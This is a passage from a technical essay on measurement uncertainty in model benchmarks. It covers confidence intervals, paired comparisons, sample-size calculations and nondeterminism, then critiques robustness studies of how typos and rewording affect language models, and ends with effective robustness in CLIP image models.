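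$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval for ChatGPT's 14 errors in 78 runs from 11% to 28%, and the interval for text-davinci-002's 22 errors runs from 19% to 39%. The intervals overlap a good deal, although the published scores, 18.0 and 28.2, look far apart. ChatGPT's lead on SST-2 is one question, with 59 errors against 60.

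These methods don't work for the published F1 scores, because F1 is not a simple average over questions. Bowyer and colleagues calculate an F1 interval from the counts of each kind of right and wrong answer, which the ChatGPT study does not report. As a rough guide, a model that got 20 of 100 medical cases right would have an accuracy interval from 13% to 29%, so ChatGPT's lead of 0.6 points on DDXPlus is very weak evidence that it performs better.

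Brown and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2020, estimating a standard deviation of 1.2 points for GPT-3's scores on the development set of ANLI's third round. Wang and colleagues admitted that using small datasets was controversial, but they reported their scores without margins of error.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which examples were sampled, and not for problems such as wrong labels. One of the ChatGPT errors that Wang and colleagues print is on a Flipkart review that begins "worst product dont buy" and says that smoke came out of the product. ChatGPT called the review negative, but the dataset labels it positive. A confidence interval also does not extend the result to other kinds of question. The Flipkart test contains only reviews of 150 to 160 characters, so even a very precise score would apply only to reviews of about that length.

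### Comparing two models question by question

Two overlapping intervals do not settle whether one model is better than the other, because both models answered the same questions. If a question is hard for both, it lowers both scores and has no effect on the difference. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each question. Suppose only model A is right on $b$ questions and only model B is right on $c$ questions. Then

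$$\text{lead of A}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The questions that both models get right or both get wrong count only towards $n$. On QQP, ChatGPT made 8 fewer errors than text-davinci-002, so $b-c=8$. The paper does not give $b$ and $c$ themselves, and the conclusion depends on them:

| | All of ChatGPT's errors shared | No errors shared |
|---|---|---|
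| Only ChatGPT right ($b$) | 8 | 22 |
| Only text-davinci-002 right ($c$) | 0 | 14 |
| ChatGPT's lead | 10.3 points | 10.3 points |
| 95% interval | 3.5 to 17.0 | −4.6 to 25.2 |

With counts this small, it is safer to ask how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction. Eight tosses split 8 to 0 less than 1% of the time, while 36 tosses split 22 to 14 or more unevenly about 24% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, ChatGPT's lead on QQP is convincing only if text-davinci-002 correctly answered at most two of the questions ChatGPT got wrong.

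On ANLI, ChatGPT led BART-L by 2.4 points, or about 28 of the 1,200 questions. If each model had answered a separate set of that size, the margin of error on the lead would be about 4 points either way. Comparing their answers question by question would narrow that margin, but the lead would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if there were no more than about 200 questions that just one model got right. If the models' errors were unrelated, there would be about 590 such questions.

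Totals alone are not enough to compare models, so testers should publish every answer each model gave. Wang and colleagues released their code and results. If the release includes the individual answers, anyone can do the paired calculation.

The evidence for ChatGPT's overall lead on AdvGLUE is stronger than the evidence for its lead on most single tasks. Across the five tasks, it made 183 errors in 576 items (31.8%), while its closest rival, text-davinci-003, made 248 (43.1%). The difference is 11.3 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points even without pairing the two models' results by item. Bowyer and colleagues warn against treating questions from different tasks as one random sample, so ChatGPT's clear lead applies to this particular mix of tasks.

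Paired comparison is also the right method for measuring robustness. The original and misspelt versions of a question form a pair. Here $b$ is the number of questions the model gets right only in the original version, and $c$ is the number it gets right only in the misspelt version.

### How many questions a test needs

Testers can also calculate in advance how many questions they need. Miller gives a formula for the number that lets a tester detect a true difference $\delta$ with a chosen probability. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% standard, with right-or-wrong marks and one run per model, the formula comes to approximately

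$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. The table shows the result for three values of $d$.

| True difference | $d$ = 10% | $d$ = 20% | $d$ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 160 | 310 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 1,300 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,700 | 3,500 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 16,000 | 31,000 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. In Miller's own example, which assumes that random variation between runs has been removed, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. The largest AdvGLUE tasks in the ChatGPT study have 148 items each, which by the table's calculation is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more if $d$ is 20%.

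Altered versions of a question do not count as extra questions. A tester who writes 20 versions each of 50 questions has 1,000 items, but a model that cannot do the underlying problem will probably fail all 20 versions. Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which adds the correlations between items of the same group:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

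Here $s_{i,c}$ is the mark for item $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average mark. In the earlier grid of four questions, each in four versions, the model got 10 of the 16 answers right. Treating the 16 answers as independent gives a standard error of 12 percentage points, while clustering them by question gives 21. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the one that assumes independence.

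Clustered intervals are unreliable when there are few groups, as in this grid. Bowyer and colleagues found that they were still too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals of the right width.

### Repeated runs

Wang and colleagues report one score per model and task and no repeated runs. A second run could have moved ChatGPT's 59 errors on SST-2 to 57 or 62. Miller separates such variation between runs from the luck of the draw. If the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $x_i$ and the tester averages $K$ runs, the variance of the final score is

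$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}{K}\right)$$

More runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the probabilities $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Extra runs can still help a lot when no questions can be added to the test. Under similar assumptions, going from one run to ten on a test of 198 questions lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

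Some testers try to avoid the problem by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always chooses the most probable one. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes what the test measures. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies across a set of true-or-false questions, spread evenly between one third and 1. Its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gets the questions where its chance was above 50% right and the others wrong, so it scores 75%. Temperature zero is appropriate for testing if the people who deploy the model also use it.

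Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which an open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

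The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes requests from several customers together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the additions. The result for one customer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

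Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds and the standard software took 26. Testers who run open models themselves can accept the slower speed, but customers of a paid service usually cannot choose how the provider does its calculations.

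Rounding differences would probably have changed few of the one-word labels in the ChatGPT study. They matter more for models that reason in writing before they answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences early in the reasoning can lead to a different line of thought and affect accuracy. Changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can cause these differences.

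### How newer models score

The August 2026 version of *aiXamine* includes AdvGLUE scores for GPT-5 and other models from 2025. GPT-5's QQP score appears to correspond to 16 wrong answers out of 78, two more than ChatGPT gave in 2023. This does not show that GPT-5 is less robust, because a difference of two questions is well within the margin of error and the prompts and settings may differ from those of the ChatGPT study.

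A much stronger model did no better, which is more surprising, especially as it could have seen these questions in training. Debatable labels are a plausible explanation, since some remain even after AdvGLUE's filtering. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found a similar problem in the ordinary version of MNLI. They examined 40 answers by Llama 3.1 405B that are marked wrong in the dataset, and all 40 questions were at least somewhat ambiguous. In one case, 31 of 100 human annotators gave the same answer as the model.

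*aiXamine* also reports a very low score for adversarial robustness, which it measures by combining AdvGLUE with a related set, AdvGLUE++. A model trained on another model's outputs scored 2.6, compared with 56.9 for a model with the same base architecture. The paper describes this as a collapse of robustness, but the questions have only two or three possible answers, so guessing would score far above 2.6. Many of the replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could use, which would be a serious fault but a different one from being fooled by altered text.

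No comparable ANLI score for a frontier model from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Madaan and colleagues noted in 2024 that, of the papers introducing large language models, only GPT-3's had reported a score on any natural language inference benchmark. They tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on ANLI's third round. The models did rather poorly zero-shot, and none exceeded 70% accuracy even with worked examples in the prompt. ChatGPT's 55.3% error rate corresponds to 44.7% accuracy, but it is hard to compare with these results because Madaan and colleagues used the development set instead of the test set, models without chat training, and option probabilities instead of written answers.

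The distribution-shift tests are no easier to repeat. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* reused Flipkart and DDXPlus to test Llama 2 and Mixtral models. It also selected Flipkart reviews of 150 to 160 characters, but Wang and colleagues had found 331 such reviews, while the later study found about 1,200 and tested the first 300. The two studies therefore used different samples despite describing the same selection rule.

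## How much small changes of wording matter, and whether accuracy explains it

In 2026 two research groups reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether robustness needs a separate test. Romanou and colleagues, who made Brittlebench, call robustness "a distinct axis of model behavior" that average accuracy cannot reveal. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that models become robust to rewording as they master a task, so researchers can put less effort into measuring robustness separately. If that is right, testers can learn most of what a robustness test would show from an ordinary accuracy score.

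### How far accuracy fell

Romanou and colleagues applied 15 perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. They also ran a smaller test on mathematics problems from GSM8K and programming tasks from HumanEval. They tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a setting that many evaluators use to reduce computation.

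The table gives zero-shot results for five of the eight models on the multiple-choice benchmarks. All drops are in percentage points.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Mean of the four | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.58 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.13 | 4.1 |
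| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.63 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.23 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.45 | 4.7 |

The figure for each type of perturbation is the drop under the worst perturbation of that type. The "mean of the four", the average that Romanou and colleagues report, is therefore an average of four worst cases. The last column is the plain average over all 15 perturbations, calculated from their detailed results.

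Llama 3.1 8B loses more than twice as much as GPT-5 by the published worst-case figure, but the two are close by the plain average, at 4.7 points for Llama and 4.1 for GPT-5. Llama did very badly on a couple of perturbations but gained two or three points on each of the paraphrases, and the worst-case figure leaves out those gains.

Random variation also inflates the drop when it is measured from the worst of several scores. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they cannot estimate by how much. Their confidence intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. The interval for GPT-5's 5.7-point drop on paraphrases runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

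The paper's headline figure, a fall in average performance of up to about 21%, comes from testing Llama 3.1 8B with five quotation marks at each end of the question. The model's accuracy halved from 43.5% to 21.9%, about what guessing would give. Some of this loss may come from replies that lacked the required answer tag.

The mathematics results give more reason to suspect the scoring. On unaltered GSM8K problems, Llama 3.3 70B got 53.8% right in Brittlebench. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 95% for the same model on a sample of 100 problems in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. If the Brittlebench set-up understated the model's accuracy by some 40 points even on unaltered problems, the drops it recorded on GSM8K are hard to interpret. Adding context raised the Brittlebench score to 65.6%, perhaps only because more replies then had the right format.

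GPT-5's scores also follow an odd pattern. It scored between 73% and 75% on the original questions and with all three kinds of padding, but no higher than 70.4% under any of the other 12 perturbations. One of those 12 only adds spaces around punctuation, yet it lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points and no other model's by more than about one. Because such different changes produced similar drops, the cause could be a difference between two batches of runs. Repeating the runs would show whether it is.

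### Why typos do more harm than extra words

The losses from word-level noise are the most dependable part of these results because they are similar for all eight models, at 6.5 to 9.4 points. The noise was heavy, with a 50% chance of a typo in each word, but Zhu and colleagues found large losses with only a tenth of the words altered. In their test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, got 84.5% of GSM8K problems right. Its accuracy fell to 70.6% when they replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent characters. With fillers such as "um" and "you know" inserted, its accuracy was 84.0%.

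They explain the difference by how words split into tokens. Common words are usually one token each. A misspelling breaks a word into fragments that rarely appear together in the model's training data, whereas "um" adds a familiar token and leaves the other words intact. Two further tests on Llama 3.3 70B fit this explanation, as neither change did much harm. One replaced words with others that sound the same, which breaks up no words. The other added errors typical of scanned text, which break up many words, but into familiar pieces.

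The effect of typos also depends on which words they hit. Zhu and colleagues took mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and added typos to either that sentence or an equally long part of the problem itself. Typos in the problem lowered scores by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for typos in the irrelevant sentence. When a swap hit a number, a previously correct answer became wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise.

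This last result is partly due to a fault in the test. If a typo swaps the digits of 15 to make 51, a model that correctly solves the new problem is still marked wrong. Romanou and colleagues avoided this by keeping typos out of equations and mathematical expressions. The smaller losses they found from typos on mathematical questions are therefore a better measure of robustness, although the larger losses Zhu and colleagues found may be closer to what happens when a customer mistypes an amount.

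Real messages can have several flaws at once. When Romanou and colleagues applied two perturbations to MMLU questions, one after the other, Qwen3-8B's score fell by as much as 45 points, far more than with either perturbation alone. The result also depended on which perturbation came first.

### Rankings and the share of variance

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This comparison did not include GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. The 63% includes any change in ranking on any benchmark, even if only two models with nearly equal scores swapped ranks. Repeating the original prompts would presumably have changed some of the rankings too.

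The ranking of the six models is more stable when each model's accuracy is averaged over the six benchmarks, but it still changes under 6 of the 15 perturbations. In four of those six, Llama 3.1 70B overtakes Llama 3.3 70B, which started only 1.7 points ahead. The most serious change comes from quotation marks, which lower Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 78.5% to 62.0% and put it behind the smaller Qwen3-4B, at 68.5%. That weakness matters when choosing between those two models, at least for software that puts quotation marks around users' messages.

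Romanou and colleagues also attribute about half of the variance in scores to wording for most open-weight models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. These shares are upper limits, and they can be misleadingly high for a model that is almost always right.

Guessing has the same effect at the other end of the accuracy scale. If a model in effect picks an option at random for each version of a question, its marks vary within every question, but its average mark hardly differs from one question to the next. With 16 versions of each question, more than 90% of the variance would be attributed to wording.

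Wording had its largest share of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, where it accounted for more than half. Romanou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have nearly mastered the material. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and the nine open-weight models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested on it averaged about 45%. For models at that level, guessing is a better explanation of why wording matters so much.

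### With and without worked examples

Worked examples in the prompt made the rankings more stable. Averaged over the 15 perturbations, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.82 zero-shot and 0.90 few-shot. The correlations were 0.82 and 0.95 with typos, and 0.88 and 0.97 with split words. Padding disturbed the order most in both settings, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.74 for quotation marks and 0.63 and 0.74 for line breaks.

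The drops in accuracy, averaged over the worst perturbation of each type, do not support the conclusion that examples make models more robust.

| Model | Original accuracy, zero-shot | Original accuracy, few-shot | Mean drop, zero-shot | Mean drop, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 77.9 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 76.7 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 75.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
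| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 67.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 63.4 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 33.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Typos lowered the scores of three of the six models considerably more when the prompt included examples, and only Llama 3.3 70B lost clearly less. Developers therefore can't assume that adding examples protects a prompt against typos.

The examples also lowered the accuracy of five of the six models on unaltered questions, which is unusual. Perhaps the examples led the models to answer in the same style instead of inside the required tag. If so, a better-designed few-shot prompt might have given smaller drops. Romanou and colleagues report few-shot results only for the open-weight models, so it is unclear how the examples would have affected GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5.

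### The case that accuracy is enough

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from IMDB film reviews to GPQA. Each question appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two phrasings, two or four worked examples, two temperatures and three noise settings: no noise, a different character in place of each space, or long random strings at both ends of the prompt. Because every prompt contained examples, all of their own results are few-shot.

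Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in output consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer every time. On IMDB, all nine models had an accuracy between 95% and 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Consistency fell as the datasets got harder. Existing results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, show the same relationship, with a correlation of 0.91 between accuracy and robustness across datasets.

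They conclude that a model's robustness depends mainly on how well it has mastered the task, and that very high accuracy can indicate that it is ready for reliable use. On this view, current tests make models look fragile because researchers have run them mostly on tasks that are still hard for models.

### Is the link partly arithmetic?

High accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in 24 configurations and gets 99% of the 2,400 answers right. The 24 wrong answers can affect at most 24 questions, so the model must be consistent on at least 76. A strong correlation between accuracy and consistency is therefore unsurprising among highly accurate models.

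Ashury-Tahan and colleagues anticipated this objection and compared each result with $p^{24}$, the consistency expected from independent answers by a model with accuracy $p$. On IMDB this baseline was between 33% and 54%, far below the models' actual consistency of 81% to 94%.

However, the baseline also assumes that every question is equally hard. Let $x_i$ be the chance that the model answers question $i$ correctly in any one version. If the answers are independent, the expected share of questions that it gets right in all $m$ versions is the average of $x_i^m$, and

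$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^{m}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\right)^{m}$$

The two sides are equal only if all the questions are equally hard. For example, suppose a model always gets half of the questions right and has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right. Its accuracy is 80%, so the baseline is about 0.5%. But the model is consistent on at least 50% of the questions, a hundred times the baseline, without any special resistance to rewording. Real datasets always contain a mix of easy and hard questions, so beating this baseline is not evidence that models are more robust than their accuracy implies.

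A fairer baseline would be to give a model the same prompt 24 times. If its answers varied as much as they did across the 24 configurations, wording would not be the cause. Neither group did this. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for product recommendations and reports less agreement between reworded prompts than between repeated runs of the same prompt. So wording can affect answers beyond chance variation, at least on a task without a single right answer.

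Another weakness of the 92.4% figure is that it pools six datasets of very different difficulty. Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA. About 87% of the variance in accuracy, calculated from the published scores, lies between datasets, and only 13% lies between models on the same dataset. The correlation therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks. It is much weaker evidence about which of two models will be steadier on the same task, which is usually what someone choosing a model needs to know.

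The ToRR results show that higher accuracy does not always come with higher robustness, even within one dataset. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness score, 0.63. ToRR bases robustness on how much a model's score on a question varies, so a model that fails every time is rated as very robust.

Even on IMDB, a task the models had nearly mastered, they changed their answer in at least one configuration on 6% to 19% of the reviews. That may be fine for a company gauging its customers' general mood. It is a poor basis for suggesting that accuracy can be used as a proxy for consistency in health care, where the answer for an individual patient should not depend on a stray character.

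Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no closed models and no strong attacks. They used only random noise and harmless rewording. The lack of strong attacks matters more for their advice to focus less on robustness, because a model with 97% accuracy on ordinary reviews may still have weak points that an attacker could find.

### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

The clearest counterexample to the idea that accuracy explains consistency is in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' data. OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on that 22-point difference is about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. On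 MMLU, the two models were 6 points apart in accuracy and 40 points apart in consistency.

Brittlebench includes a similar pair of models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B scored 78.6% and 78.5% on clean questions, but their published mean drops are 2.58 and 6.63. Almost all of that gap comes from quotation marks, which lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 16.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9. On the other 14 perturbations, both models lost about 1.5 points on average. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on clean questions did not reveal this weakness.

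Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, found larger differences on a task closer to everyday use. They gave models 500 requests to a voice assistant, such as a request to set an alarm, and asked them to name what the user wanted. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model, at 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points when the requests contained typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and lost 1.3 points, so with typos both models scored about 60%. The study used only one random set of typos, and another set might give somewhat different losses. But other reasonably accurate models lost up to 25.9 points, and the choice of typos alone can't explain such a wide spread.

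Kodavali and Singh found no clear link between size and robustness among open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Typos lowered the score of Phi-4, one of the largest models they tested, by 9.8 points on the reasoning benchmark MuSR, while Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly. A very small model may seem robust only because its accuracy was already close to chance and could not fall much further.

Both groups' data support a more modest claim than either makes: models answer more consistently on tasks where they are more accurate. Accuracy is therefore a fair guide to which tasks are least affected by small changes of wording. When two models have similar accuracy on the same task, a tester still has to measure their robustness to know which is more consistent.

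### Does reasoning help?

Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly more robust to typos (such as "plnats" for "plants"), missing function words and extra spaces. Its accuracy fell by 2.79 points without reasoning, from 92.00% to 89.21%, and by 2.38 points with reasoning, from 93.02% to 90.64%. The difference between these drops is statistically significant because the test covered more than 80,000 questions, but it is too small to matter much in practice.

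These scores are well above the 78.6% in the main results, and the drops are smaller than the average drop of 5.1 points that the same three perturbations caused there. One likely reason is that this analysis left out every question for which the program could not extract an answer. It also pooled all the questions instead of giving each benchmark equal weight. Some of the apparent sensitivity to typos in the main results may therefore be trouble with the answer format.

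Zhu and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-5.4, a newer model than the GPT-5 in Brittlebench. On unaltered questions, it scored 90.8% with reasoning off and 90.5% with reasoning set to high. Keyboard typos lowered its score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when the model reasons at length, it carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it.

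The evidence for this is weak. They tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the two settings differed by 23 correct answers out of 400 on the misspelt questions. That difference is about equal to the margin of error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The effect of reasoning also varied between benchmarks. It made the loss of accuracy much worse on HellaSwag, where a model picks the best continuation of a text, but halved it on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

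In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a GSM8K problem, sometimes with a mistake in them, and had the models finish it. A false calculation cut the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%, while larger models lost much less. Switching units partway through, such as from minutes to seconds, also lowered the accuracy of mid-sized models, even though the steps remained mathematically valid. Because this test puts the error directly into the reasoning, it doesn't measure how often a typo in the question would cause one. But the results suggest that Zhu and colleagues' explanation fits small models better than a large one like GPT-5.4.

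Reasoning can reduce a model's sensitivity to wording only if there is an answer to work out. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* measures agreement between two recommendation lists as the number of brands in both divided by the number in either. For prompts that differed only cosmetically, agreement was 0.288 for one model at low reasoning effort, and high effort changed it by no more than 0.05. There was no single correct list, so extra reasoning gave the model no reason to settle on the same brands.

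### Results for newer models

Models newer than those in Brittlebench have so far been tested mainly in small or specialised studies. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with a search system built for a geography platform. On paraphrased questions, the two models scored 77 and 74 and the search system scored 66. This ranking differed from the one in the main comparison, but the main comparison used a different selection of questions, so the new wording may not be the cause. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote the paraphrases, which might have given it an advantage.

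*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a more careful check of how rewording affects four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it examines what they choose to deal with first rather than their accuracy. One model rewrote 285 prompts, and two others compared each rewrite with the original and rejected any that failed their criteria, which left 262. None of the four tested models shifted its choices by a statistically reliable amount, but the test could easily have missed a modest effect. On one measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 14.7% to 11.7%, and the confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 0.3.

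## Comparing models that start from different accuracy

A model that is good at a task usually scores well on both familiar and shifted data, so a high score on shifted data doesn't necessarily mean that the model is unusually robust. The drop between the two scores isn't a fair measure either, because the typical drop depends on a model's accuracy on familiar data. Image researchers therefore compared each model's score on shifted data with the score they would expect from its accuracy on familiar data.

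### Actual accuracy minus expected accuracy

The tester first measures many models on a reference dataset and on a shifted one, then plots shifted accuracy against reference accuracy. On many image datasets the points fall close to a single curve. The curve becomes roughly a straight line once the tester converts both accuracies to logits:

$$\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The fraction is the odds of a right answer. A model with 75% accuracy gets three answers right for every one it gets wrong, so its odds are 3. Logits are useful for comparing accuracies because going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% reduces them by only 2%.

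Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline $\beta$ and the effective robustness $\rho$ of a model $f$, which Taori and colleagues had proposed in 2020, as

$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big)$$

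Here expit turns a logit back into an accuracy, and a linear regression on the baseline models gives $w$ and $b$. Effective robustness is the model's actual accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy the baseline predicts.

Suppose the fit gives $w=1$ and $b=-\ln 3$, so the shift divides a typical model's odds by three. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Reference accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Drop | Effective robustness |
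|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 72% | 18 | −3 |
| B | 75% | 50% | 58% | 17 | +8 |

A typical model that starts at 90% accuracy loses 15 points on the shifted data, while one that starts at 75% loses 25. Models A and B lose almost the same number of points, so comparing their drops doesn't show that A does slightly worse than its reference accuracy predicts and B does much better. Model A still scores 14 points higher than model B on the shifted data.

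A is still the better choice for anyone using one of these two models on the shifted data. Effective robustness is useful to researchers who want to know whether something about B's training would make other models more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore advised developers of new methods to also improve relative robustness, which is the gain in shifted accuracy.

Making a model worse can also raise its effective robustness. For example, a hypothetical model lies exactly on the baseline, with 90% accuracy on the reference data and 75% on the shifted data. Making a random half of its answers wrong lowers these accuracies to 45% and 37.5%. The baseline predicts 21% on the shifted data for a model with 45% reference accuracy, so the altered model has an effective robustness of +16 points.

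In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran over a hundred experiments with different prompts for the image model CLIP. Some prompts raised its effective robustness, but only by lowering its accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

### What zero-shot CLIP gained, and what training took away

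CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images. It classifies a new image by checking which description, such as "a photo of a goldfinch", fits best, so it needs no training on a particular benchmark's labels. Earlier image models, which had mostly trained on ImageNet itself, lost about 12 points of accuracy on new photos collected in almost the same way as ImageNet's. CLIP lost about 6, according to Fang and colleagues.

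The difference is larger on images that look less like ImageNet's. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* reports these accuracies for a standard model and a CLIP model that share a basic design, called ResNet-50:

| Test set | Content | Standard model | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photos | 76.1 | 59.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photos, collected in a similar way | 62.7 | 52.6 |
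| ObjectNet | Objects at unusual angles and in unusual places | 35.8 | 39.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 22.2 | 35.5 |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions | 35.1 | 60.5 |

On average, CLIP keeps 79% of its ImageNet accuracy on the four shifted sets, and the standard model keeps 51%. These averages exclude a fifth set, ImageNet-A, because its makers chose photos that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so the standard model was bound to score poorly. It scores 0.8% there and CLIP scores 22.8%, so including the set would make the contrast look starker.

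*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reported that zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap by up to 75%, and also tested the effect of training CLIP on ImageNet. The researchers kept CLIP's image features fixed and fitted a simple classifier to them using ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in three years. But almost all of the effective robustness disappeared, and average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, with losses of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

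Much of that loss comes from subtracting a higher predicted score. The predicted score rose with the reference score, while the actual shifted score barely moved. Accuracy on sketches fell by about 3 points, much less than "almost all of the robustness" suggests.

A second comparison avoids this problem. A classifier fitted to 16 examples of each kind of object matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse on the shifted sets. Because the two had the same ImageNet accuracy, they had the same predicted score on the shifted sets, so training on ImageNet examples had made CLIP less robust.

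How much robustness remains after fine-tuning seems to depend on the model and the training method. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a range of CLIP models on ImageNet. The models' effective robustness fell but remained significant for almost all of the original training sets.

### Tracing the gain to the training data

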